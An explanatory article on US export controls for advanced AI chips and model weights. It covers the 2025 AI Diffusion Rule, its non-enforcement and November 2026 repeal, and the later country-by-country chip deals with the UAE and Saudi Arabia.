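# US policy on exporting frontier AI after the AI Diffusion Rule

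## What the 2025 rule would have required of exported models and their hosts

US export controls on artificial intelligence determine who outside the country may receive American AI chips and models, and on what terms. Until January 2025 they covered chips, chipmaking equipment and closely related items. That month the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls on civilian goods, including those with military uses, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). This regulation, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the controls to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The rule would have required a license to send the weights of the most advanced private models anywhere in the world, and it set security conditions for the foreign data centers that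 held them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS later that year told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and said it would rescind it by formal notice.

### Licenses, exceptions and exports

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR include a long list of sensitive goods, software and technology, and each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The ECCN for advanced AI chips is 3A090. BIS created 4E091 for model weights, where the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, as opposed to hardware or software. Each entry describes the item in technical terms, gives the reason for control and indicates which destinations an exporter needs a license for. An exporter usually needs no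 license for an item that no specific entry covers, unless the buyer or intended use is restricted.

A license is permission from BIS for a particular transaction. BIS publishes in advance whether it is inclined to approve each kind of application. An applicant can expect approval under a "presumption of approval" but must persuade BIS not to refuse under a "presumption of denial." BIS can also attach license conditions, which are duties that bind the parties to the license. A license exception is a standing permission in the regulations that lets an exporter ship without applying if it meets the exception's terms. The exporter bears the risk of misreading those terms.

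An export can be a physical shipment abroad or an electronic transfer, so copying weights from a server in Virginia to one in Frankfurt is an export. Moving an item onward from Germany to India is a "reexport", and handing it to another company inside Germany is an "in-country transfer". US controls can apply to both. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's country. An AI developer could therefore need a license to give a foreign engineer on its own staff in San Francisco access to controlled weights.

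### Remote use of a computer

Most people use an AI model by sending a question to a remote computer and reading the answer, without ever receiving the model's weights. BIS set out its position on remote computing long before this became common, in letters to companies that asked. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted that BIS was the only one of the main US export agencies to have given formal guidance on cloud computing.

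In the earliest of these letters, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) held that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. But it was exporting if it sent customers controlled software, or unpublished manuals, so that they could connect. A separate section of the EAR also still applied. It requires Americans to get a license for any service they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere.

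The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) addressed a harder case. A company let customers abroad run an application on a server without downloading it, and asked whether foreign government users would need a license if the application was restricted encryption software. BIS found that no software was exported, so it had no basis for requiring a license. It then considered a storefront outside the United States. A license exception allowed the company to export the software to most non-government hosts, and when government users ran it there, "no reexport of the software would take place". DeButts (2014), in a summary for the law firm DLA Piper, took the letter to complete the explanation of how cloud companies could serve customers abroad without export authorization.

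The same reasoning applies fairly easily to AI. The export happens when the weights reach the host's disks, and users' later use of the model from their own countries is not a further export of the weights. The 2014 letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left some doubt, because it allowed that remote use might involve an export of *technology* even where it involved no export of software, and BIS later classified model weights as technology. BIS resolved that doubt for practical purposes in the AI Diffusion Rule, where it stated that it was placing no new restrictions on access through user applications or application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other programs send requests to a hosted model.

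### Which weights needed a license

BIS gave several reasons for controlling weights specifically. A model's architecture and supporting code are often public or can be reverse engineered, but an advanced model's weights can be produced only by training for months on thousands of advanced chips. Someone who has the weights can also more easily remove the developer's safeguards, such as those against helping someone make a chemical weapon. Theft is also nearly irreversible, because a thief can copy the weights and send them anywhere immediately.

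The entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations". Parameters meant every value the model learned in training. Operations meant the arithmetic done in the first training run and all later training, including fine-tuning, but not in collecting and curating data. BIS used this count as a stand-in for capability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It set the threshold at 10^26 because weaker models were already on servers around the world and foreign developers offered such models too, so controlling them would have achieved nothing.

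BIS also specified how to count training operations. In a simple, fully connected layer with N parameters, each piece of training data requires 2N operations going forward through the network and 4N going back, so training on D pieces of data takes 6ND operations. By the same arithmetic, a model with one trillion parameters would exceed the rule's threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models train on.

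A developer could not stay below the threshold by having a large model write the training data for a smaller one. If more than ten percent of the training operations were spent on unpublished data from a single generating model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the generating model's weights were private, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it.

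The entry did not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. BIS knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time, and it judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for now. The entry also excluded published models that a company had trained further in private, up to a limit explained below.

Closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, could also be exempt if they were no better than what anyone could download. To set the limit, BIS used an estimate of how many operations the most efficient published methods would need to match the open-weight model that performed best on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. A closed model trained with fewer operations than that needed no license under the entry. The working threshold was therefore 10^26 operations or this estimate, whichever was higher, and BIS specified that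 the estimate should not fall when algorithms improved. If the estimate had been 3 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have needed no license under the entry. An exporter could classify its own model using guidance or technical opinions that the government published, or ask BIS for a ruling.

A private version of a published model came under control only if its extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the same open-weight estimate, whichever was higher.

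The entry also affected foreign developers, because BIS claimed jurisdiction over weights trained abroad if the training ran on advanced chips or servers subject to the EAR. Later fine-tuning on other machines did not remove the model from that jurisdiction.

### Where the weights could go

BIS divided the world into three groups. The first consisted of the United States and eighteen partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The group at the other end consisted of Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. All other countries fell in between, including India, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates.

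For weights, a company's headquarters mattered more than its location. The only license exception available was a new one, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). It allowed exports to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's, in one of the nineteen listed countries. The receiving entity could be anywhere outside Macau and Group D:5, but it had to store the weights in a facility that met specified security conditions. Other recipients needed a license, and BIS would presume denial for any company with its headquarters outside the listed countries. (BIS was less than consistent about the remaining applications. One passage of its explanation announces a presumption of denial for all of them, while another announces a presumption of approval for listed destinations, which is the version that National Law Review gave its readers.)

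BIS also waived the license requirement for deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies from the listed countries, so a foreign engineer employed by one of them in San Francisco could have kept working without an export license.

There were more ways to export chips. Controls on them use a measure of computing power called total processing performance (TPP), and a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more fell under the strictest entry. Exception AIA covered chips going to companies from listed countries at sites in listed countries. A second exception, Low Processing Performance, let a recipient in the first or middle group receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, and a third, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, served companies that made or warehoused chips. Middle-group companies that wanted more could apply for licenses, which BIS would presume to approve until licensed exports to their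 country reached 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, and would refuse after that.

The largest quantities went through a separate program, Data Center Validated End User (VEU) status, which lets a vetted data center receive controlled chips without a license for each shipment. BIS split this status into two types. Companies from the listed countries could seek universal status, a single approval for sites around the world. Companies from the middle group could seek national status, which covered one country at a time. The limit for each company in each country rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to just over 5 billion in 2027.

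### The conditions on a foreign host

The host's duties are in Supplement No. 10 to part 748 of the regulations. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, gives an unofficial copy. BIS wrote the supplement's nineteen numbered paragraphs for validated end users, but a company that only stored weights under exception AIA would have had to meet paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, whether or not it had validated status. Most of the rule would have taken effect for exporters on May 15, 2025, but BIS allowed until January 15, 2026 for these three paragraphs.

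| Paragraph | What the host had to do | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3, 13 | Show a record of security and compliance or a credible plan for one; have no ties to military or military-intelligence end users; end any dependence on advanced chips and networking gear from Macau or D:5 companies; be free of ownership or influence from those places | The company |
| 4 | Pass no controlled chips to entities from Macau or D:5 countries, or to listed and sanctioned parties | Chips |
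| 5 | Give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries (universal status only) | Chips |
| 6 | Keep no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the listed countries and no more than 7% in any one country there; US companies, at least half in the United States (universal status only) | Chips |
| 7 | Train no model covered by 4E091 outside the listed countries, or for customers from outside them, without BIS's permission; fine-tuning allowed up to 25% of the original training | Models |
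| 8 | Store covered weights only in listed countries, or in secure facilities elsewhere that a listed-country company owned or operated, and never in Macau or D:5 countries | Weights |
| 9 | Prevent use by the militaries and intelligence services of Macau and D:5 countries, and use for human rights abuses | Both |
| 10 | Report a count of chips, facility by facility, twice a year | Chips |
| 11 | Monitor its own compliance, keep records for five years and cooperate with BIS audits | Both |
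| 12, 19 | For national status, have an arrangement between its government and the United States; face loss of status for breaches | The approval |
| 14 | Meet a baseline of physical and computer security | Both |
| 15 | Follow AI-specific security practices, with extra rules for covered weights | Mainly weights |
| 16 | Secure chips in transit and report theft or loss within 30 days | Chips |
| 17 | Wipe and dispose of old chips in a verifiable way | Chips |
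| 18 | Vet staff and run a program against insider threats | Both |

Paragraph 14 built on standards that American government suppliers already knew. The data center had to comply with NIST 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, at the level of FedRAMP High, the US government's tier for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. BIS added nine controls from the catalogue. An accredited outside assessor had to attest to compliance every year. The host had to give advanced model weights, and any proprietary techniques for training them, the highest rating for confidentiality, integrity and availability. It also needed mechanisms to detect tampering and procedures to guard against the seizure of chips. The server core could have no windows, and the building needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion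 detection system with a 15-minute response.

Under paragraph 15, the host had to follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI systems securely and keep usage logs. It also had to keep covered weights on dedicated devices that no other organization used. For every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, the host had to determine the outgoing data rate needed for the interface's legitimate purpose and cap it at that rate.

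A stricter rule applied to any interface whose permitted data rate would let someone extract all the weights in six months or less. Such an interface could give access only through a narrow, well-defined API, which the host had to review and secure against extraction. For one terabyte of weights, the threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second.

Paragraph 18 required the host to plan how it would vet everyone with access to the data center or its systems. To give staff unescorted access, the host had to screen them against US sanctions lists and exclude anyone who had worked for a government, military or intelligence service of Macau or a D:5 country. Anyone who had worked for a private company from one of those places needed additional vetting for continuing ties.

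BIS closed the supplement with an exemption: nothing in it applied to a developer that chose to publish its weights.

### One model, two data centers

A hypothetical developer in California has a closed-weight model trained on 3 × 10^26 operations, and no open-weight model comes close. ECCN 4E091 covers the weights, and the developer wants to serve customers from Frankfurt and Mumbai.

If the company receiving the weights in Frankfurt was American or German, the developer could have used exception AIA without applying for a license. It would have had to make sure that the facility met paragraphs 14, 15 and 18. BIS required less paperwork for the weights than for the hardware. The owner of the chips in the same building would have had to sign a certificate promising, among other things, not to rent them to companies from outside the listed countries for training covered models, while the recipient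 of the weights would not have had to sign anything comparable. If the host in Frankfurt belonged to an Indian group, the exception would have been unavailable. The developer would have needed a license and faced a presumption of denial, even though the facility was in Germany.

An American cloud company could have received the weights in Mumbai under the same exception and the same three paragraphs as in Frankfurt. Getting the chips to run them would have been harder, because exception AIA did not cover chips for a site in India. For any large number of chips, the company would have needed licenses or universal validated status, and that status would have subjected it to the rest of the nineteen paragraphs, including the 7% ceiling for a single country.

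An Indian company in Mumbai with national validated status could have imported thousands of chips, but it could not have used them to host the California model at a site it both owned and ran. Paragraph 8 kept covered weights out of facilities in middle-group countries unless a company from a listed country owned or operated the facility, and a license application for the weights would have faced a presumption of denial. The Indian company could have hosted open-weight models, or closed models below the threshold. Its customers could still have used the California model through an API, with no added license requirement, while the weights stayed in Frankfurt or Virginia.

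## How the rule was set aside in 2025 and repealed in November 2026

In practice, no developer had to meet these conditions. The rule took legal effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters had until May 15 to comply, and two days before that deadline BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months, until November 19, 2026. During that time, exporters were subject to a rule that BIS had said it would not enforce, and the Commerce Department and Congress's auditors disagreed about what that meant.

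### The announcement of May 2025

BIS announced the rescission in a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Jeffery Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of the bureau, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS planned to publish a regulation formalizing the rescission and to issue a replacement, but gave no date for either.

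BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Kessler called the Biden administration's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. The chipmaker Nvidia had opposed the rule from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Foreign partners and allies had also protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

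The diplomatic complaint had some merit, because the rule would have put national limits on Poland and Switzerland, which had been able to buy advanced American chips without a license.

Four months earlier, under the previous administration, BIS (2025) had presented the rule's changes as a way to "cultivate secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI". On that view, the rule was a way to increase exports safely. Middle-group countries could still have imported large numbers of chips if their data centers met the security conditions. This addresses only part of the complaint, because meeting those conditions was a large part of the burden. A generous quota also would not have satisfied a government that objected to ranking below its neighbors.

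The new leadership set aside the controls on model weights along with the rest of the rule. The press release contains no argument against those controls, and the new leadership did not respond to the reasons BIS had given for them in January.

### Three guidance documents about chips

BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement. In *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent described them as a move from broad licensing toward helping companies monitor themselves under existing rules.

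One document warned about the use of American chips to train and run Chinese AI models. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) traces this warning to the "catch-all" controls in Part 744 of the EAR. Under these controls, an exporter that knows an item will serve a prohibited purpose, such as weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, may need a license even if the item normally requires none. A company selling chips to a cloud provider in a third country therefore had reason to ask what the provider's Chinese customers would train on them.

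Another document listed warning signs of diversion, in which a buyer that cannot get chips directly obtains them through intermediaries. Kharon, which sells sanctions and trade research, expected that exporters would have to screen customers for hidden Chinese ownership and verify customers' claims about who would use the chips and for what.

The remaining document covered advanced chips made in China, particularly Huawei's Ascend line. Nextgov reported that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls. The press release on BIS's website refers only to guidance "alerting industry to the risks" of using such chips, which for a data center operator outside China amounts to a warning rather than a ban.

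Kharon concluded that the administration was focusing more narrowly on limiting China's access to advanced chips and the models they make possible. None of the three documents addressed the 2025 rule's other concern, how well a friendly host protects an American model.

### The limits of non-enforcement

BIS was still enforcing parts of the affected sections of the EAR. In May 2026 it reminded exporters that an older requirement still applied, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). That requirement covers advanced chips going anywhere in the world to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country.

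The confusion arose because the older requirement and the 2025 rule's worldwide license requirement were in the same paragraph of the regulations, section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports BIS's explanation that the non-enforcement policy did not cover the older requirement because that requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule. A shipment of advanced chips to a Singapore data center owned by a Beijing company therefore still needed a license, although BIS would not have enforced the 2025 requirement against the same shipment to a Singaporean company.

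No list-based control covered model weights before the rule added ECCN 4E091 in 2025, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, it was no longer enforcing any list-based control on weights.

### The replacement that BIS withdrew

BIS came close to publishing a replacement in early 2026. On February 26 it sent a final rule named "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews significant regulations before publication. *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), a Chemical Facility Security News blog post, quotes the rule's entry in the government's agenda of planned regulations. According to the entry, BIS intended to rescind "portions" of the 2025 changes and issue a "more streamlined framework" for the secure deployment of advanced American AI abroad.

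That wording was more cautious than the press release. If BIS rescinded only portions of the rule, others would survive, and a framework for secure deployment could have included conditions on foreign hosts. BIS withdrew the draft on March 13, fifteen days after submitting it (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026), so the 2025 text remained in place.

### Senator Warren's question

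By then the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies and advises Congress, was considering whether BIS had set the rule aside lawfully. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, had asked in November 2025 whether the press release was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That 1996 law requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to reject the rule through special procedures. BIS had not submitted the press release to Congress or GAO.

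GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of May 12, treats the press release as two actions. The first was the planned rescission. BIS wrote in one version of the release that Commerce had "announced" a rescission and in the other that it had "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO it had only begun the process. GAO accepted this and found nothing yet to review. It added that it knew of no formal steps toward rescission, although BIS had sent a draft to the White House and withdrawn it two months earlier.

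GAO ruled against Commerce on the second action, the instruction not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The Act takes its definition of a rule from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make regulations. Broadly, a rule is an agency statement that applies to future conduct and carries out or sets out law or policy. GAO found that the instruction met this definition because it came from an agency, applied to every exporter, governed future conduct and changed official policy.

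Commerce objected that the instruction was not final. It relied on a federal appeals court's test, under which an action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. GAO replied that courts use this test to decide when a private party may sue, and that it does not determine when Congress may review a rule. GAO also did not consider the instruction provisional, because BIS had not issued it as a draft or asked for comments.

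Commerce's better argument was that an agency's choice of what to enforce is an internal matter. The Act exempts rules of agency procedure or practice that do not substantially affect outsiders, and GAO had applied this exemption to enforcement policies before. In 2018 it exempted a Justice Department memorandum ordering "zero tolerance" in prosecuting illegal entry, and in 2023 it exempted the end of a program that returned some migrants to Mexico to await their hearings. GAO said both cases were different because immigration law still determined everyone's rights and the agencies had only changed how they used their discretion.

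GAO thought its January 2026 decision on overdraft fee reporting was a closer comparison. The National Credit Union Administration had used a press statement to drop a requirement that certain credit unions report their income from these fees, and GAO had found that the change substantially affected those credit unions. BIS had likewise relieved exporters of licensing, reporting and compliance duties. GAO also cited Commerce's claim that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

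The distinction is less clear than GAO suggested. GAO also held that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect, so exporters' formal duties had not changed, much as migrants' formal rights had not. The BIS policy differs in scope, because BIS would not enforce the rule against anyone and set no date for resuming enforcement. GAO had earlier exempted a twelve-month pause in penalties for missed student loan payments because the payments remained due and the penalties would return.

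### What the decision changed

GAO cannot compel an agency to act, and its decision did not restore enforcement. Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on May 18. A resolution rejecting the non-enforcement policy would have needed the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto, so Congress was unlikely to revive the rule that way.

The law firm Pillsbury advised that the AI Diffusion Rule was still in effect and that no legally valid action excused companies from complying. The government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act, so a developer that sent covered weights to an ineligible host in June 2025 could, in principle, have faced a case as late as June 2030, under a different administration. Pillsbury thought companies could argue that they had relied on the press release, but still recommended checking transactions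 against the rule.

The firm also pointed to General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, which bars dealing in an item while knowing that someone has exported it unlawfully. That could have extended the risk from the developer to a foreign host that stored the weights. The host's own security duties formally came due in January 2026, although BIS was still not enforcing the rule.

### The repeal of November 2026

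BIS repealed the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published on November 19, 2026 at 91 FR 74970. This was an interim final rule, meaning that it took effect at once and BIS would take comments afterward, until January 19, 2027. In its press release, BIS (2026) credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with directing and writing the new rule. Most of the document concerns new controls on chips, chiefly those in foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies. BIS said the repeal formalized what it had announced in May 2025 and noted that it had never enforced the old rule.

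Morrison Foerster found that BIS removed "most" of the AI Diffusion Rule, including ECCN 4E091 and several license exceptions, but kept two significant parts. Gayed (2026) gives a longer list of deletions, by section number, in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter that welcomed the repeal. The table combines the two accounts.

| Provision | What it did | What BIS did with it |
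|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091, with its license requirement in § 742.6 | Controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models | Deleted |
| § 734.9(l) | Extended US jurisdiction to certain weights trained abroad on controlled chips | Deleted |
| Red Flag 28, in Supplement No. 3 to part 732 | Told companies to treat some training of covered models as a diversion risk and check whether the weights could be exported | Deleted |
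| Definition of "model weights", § 772.1 | Supplied the term for the entries above | Deleted |
| License Exception AIA, § 740.27, and Supplement No. 5 to part 740 | Allowed exports to companies from the listed countries on security conditions | Deleted |
| License Exception Low Processing Performance, § 740.29 | Allowed limited yearly chip exports to the first and middle groups | Deleted |
| Worldwide chip license requirement, § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) | Required a license for advanced chips to every destination | Replaced with requirements for particular destinations |
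| Data Center VEU, § 748.15 | Approved vetted data centers, with limits on their chips | Removed the 2025 limits; accounts of the rest are unclear |
| License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM), § 740.28 | Allowed exports to companies that develop, make or warehouse chips | Kept |
| Advanced computing foreign direct product rule, § 734.9(h) | Applied US controls to certain foreign-made chips | Kept, with its worldwide reach |

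The Data Center VEU entry is uncertain because Gayed writes in one place that BIS removed the program's caps and in another that it removed the whole framework. BIS created the program before the AI Diffusion Rule, which only revised it in 2025, so undoing those revisions would not by itself abolish the program.

The outcome is clearer for model weights. The host's security duties came with exception AIA, which the developer needed only because ECCN 4E091 required a license. With the license requirement gone, the host no longer has those duties, and this would be true even if BIS had kept all the security conditions for validated data centers.

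Morrison Foerster reads the repeal as restoring the chip license requirements that applied to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 before 2025. D:1 lists countries that raise national security concerns, and D:4 lists countries that raise missile technology concerns. BIS added five countries to these two lists in the repeal rule.

Exception ACM, which survived, applies only if the final customers are outside Macau and Group D:5, according to BIS's *§ 740.28 License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM)*.

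Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made outside the United States falls under the EAR if it meets two tests, one for the product and its links to American technology and the other for its destination. Manufacturers in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so without this rule BIS could not control many shipments between foreign countries. The 2025 rule extended the destination test to the whole world, and BIS kept that extension, so it can still require a license to ship a Taiwanese-made chip to Brazil. BIS deleted the corresponding provision for model weights, so training a model abroad on American chips no longer brings its weights under the EAR.

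## Licenses and agreements negotiated country by country

With the 2025 rule no longer in use, the US government set terms for AI exports mostly one buyer at a time. Its largest deals were with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, whose interest in American AI had helped prompt the rule, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS continued to require licenses for advanced chips going to both countries, which were in Country Group D:4, and this gave American officials bargaining power.

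### How a deal sets terms

A deal usually starts with an agreement between governments, under a name such as "framework" or "partnership". The governments announce plans, such as building a data center or bringing their export laws closer together. The agreement itself doesn't authorize any chip shipments, so a company that wants to ship chips must apply to BIS for a license and describe the goods, the quantity, the buyer and the expected users.

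The Departments of State, Defense and Energy then review the application. Under a 1995 executive order, each can recommend that BIS approve it, refuse it or approve it with conditions. An interagency committee handles disagreements, and a department that loses can appeal to more senior officials and eventually to the president. License conditions are often compromises reached during this process. For example, the Defense Department could drop an objection about Chinese engineers in a server hall in exchange for a condition that keeps them out.

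Once BIS issues the license, the exporter must tell the other parties, such as the foreign operator of a data center, in writing which conditions apply to them. Breaching a condition violates the EAR, and BIS can suspend or revoke the license. BIS can also demand periodic reports and send staff to check that the goods are where they should be. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the BIS rule that loosened controls on the country in July 2026.

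The public sees only some of this paperwork. Governments publish announcements and summaries of their agreements, and companies release what they choose. The Export Control Reform Act bars the Commerce Department from disclosing licenses and applications unless the secretary finds that disclosure is in the national interest. An application contains customers' names and technical designs that a company would not want competitors to read, and a detailed list of a data center's defenses could help an intruder. The chair or senior minority member of a congressional committee that oversees export controls can obtain the documents, but the committee normally has to keep them confidential too. BIS does have to publish its regulations, so anyone can read a condition that it writes into a rule.

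### The framework for the Emirates

On May 15, 2025, President Trump attended the unveiling of a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus would cover ten square miles and have 5 gigawatts of data center capacity, starting with 1 gigawatt. G42, Abu Dhabi's state-run AI company, would build it. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, said that American companies would operate the data centers and sell "American-managed cloud services" throughout the region.

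The first large project there is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank (G42, 2025). The UAE's ambassador in Washington gave a target of 200 megawatts on the campus in 2026 (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*).

Commerce did not publish a number of chips for the framework. Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans* cites US press reports of 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors a year until 2027, possibly extended to 2030. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, its Blackwell chips, the most advanced it had at the time, each have a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 36,000. Half a million of them would total at least 18 billion TPP a year, more than three times what the 2025 rule would have allowed a company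 with national validated status in 2027.

In return, the UAE promised to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, according to a White House statement quoted in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. It also made a general pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the US. The National (2026) reported in April 2026 that, according to the State Department, the UAE still stood by that pledge. Some of the money has begun to arrive. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *UAE’s AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026) reported that Core42, a G42 subsidiary, had taken 20 megawatts of capacity in a converted office building. That is a tenth of the capacity the ambassador expected on the Abu Dhabi campus that year, though it is only one project.

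### Microsoft's licenses

Microsoft described its UAE licenses in late 2025. Under the Biden administration, it had obtained permission to bring in the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, in a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. In September 2025, the Commerce Department approved another 60,400 A100 equivalents, in the form of Blackwell-generation GB300s. Microsoft runs the chips in its own data centers in the country.

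The A100 dates from 2020 and has a TPP of 4,992, so a count in A100 equivalents is larger than the number of newer chips it represents. If Microsoft converted by TPP, the September approval covered about 300 million TPP, or fewer than 8,500 GB300s.

Microsoft expects to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE from 2023 through 2029, including $1.5 billion on a stake in G42 and more than $10 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure. The company stressed that it had not raised this money there.

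Microsoft also reported using these chips to provide models from OpenAI and Anthropic, along with open-source models and its own. A chip can run a model only with the weights loaded into its memory. Taken literally, the report means that Microsoft was already hosting the weights of American closed models in the UAE. The 2025 rule put the UAE in its middle group of countries, and paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 would have applied to the data center.

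### G42 and Humain

On November 19, 2025, the US Commerce Department authorized exports to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi government-backed AI company. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows each company to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)", or up to 70,000 between them. The word "equivalent" leaves room for other products with the same total computing power.

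Each authorization is for at least 1.26 billion TPP, more than four times Microsoft's September approval, although the number Microsoft announced is larger. Each authorization also exceeds the 2025 rule's three-year licensing allowance of 790 million TPP for an entire middle-group country. G42 might still have obtained that many chips under the rule by qualifying for national validated status and accepting the published security conditions.

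The companies themselves are the buyers. This is a change for G42 from May, when Lutnick described a campus that American companies would operate. Stargate UAE partly follows the earlier plan, since G42 is building that cluster for OpenAI.

The Saudi side of the arrangement began during President Trump's visit to Riyadh in May 2025, when the White House announced a Saudi commitment to invest $600 billion in the United States. This included a plan by the Saudi company DataVolt to put $20 billion into American AI data centers and energy infrastructure. In November, Saudi Arabia raised the commitment to almost $1 trillion, and the two governments signed an AI partnership. Business Recorder's *US authorizes export of advanced American semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025) noted that Commerce's announcement coincided with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to the United States.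 The $600 billion was a general investment total not tied to the number of chips, unlike the UAE's promise to match its own data centers with American ones.

### License-free chips from July 2026

BIS changed the UAE's position much further with a rule that took effect on July 10, 2026. It removed the country from Group D:4 and from D:3, which lists countries that raise chemical and biological weapons concerns, and added it to A:5, a group of close partners that qualify for more license exceptions. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that companies outside Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 could by then generally receive advanced chips without a license. But BIS kept the license requirement for the UAE and waived it only for recipients it had approved by name or category.

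The waiver applies only if the final consignee and every end user of the chips in the UAE are on the approved list. UAE government agencies are on the list, but state-owned corporations and government contractors are not. The list also includes eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. The two Emirati companies on it are G42 and Core42. BIS set no limit on quantity. It also said it intended to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, for chips and servers going to the UAE.

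The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027. To keep them, the companies must become "U.S. companies" by then or apply again. BIS did not define "U.S. companies." G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to Bloomberg reporting that The Next Web summarized.

Other companies can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS gave the Defense and Energy Departments no formal role in this decision, although they can review ordinary license applications.

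BIS cannot attach security conditions to a license when an export does not need one, and it did not replace those conditions with a security standard for data centers. Section 750.7 of the EAR also generally releases exporters and foreign recipients from old license conditions once the same goods can go to those recipients without a license. The July rule may therefore have ended the conditions that Microsoft accepted in September 2025 and G42 accepted in November, unless separate agreements also bind the companies.

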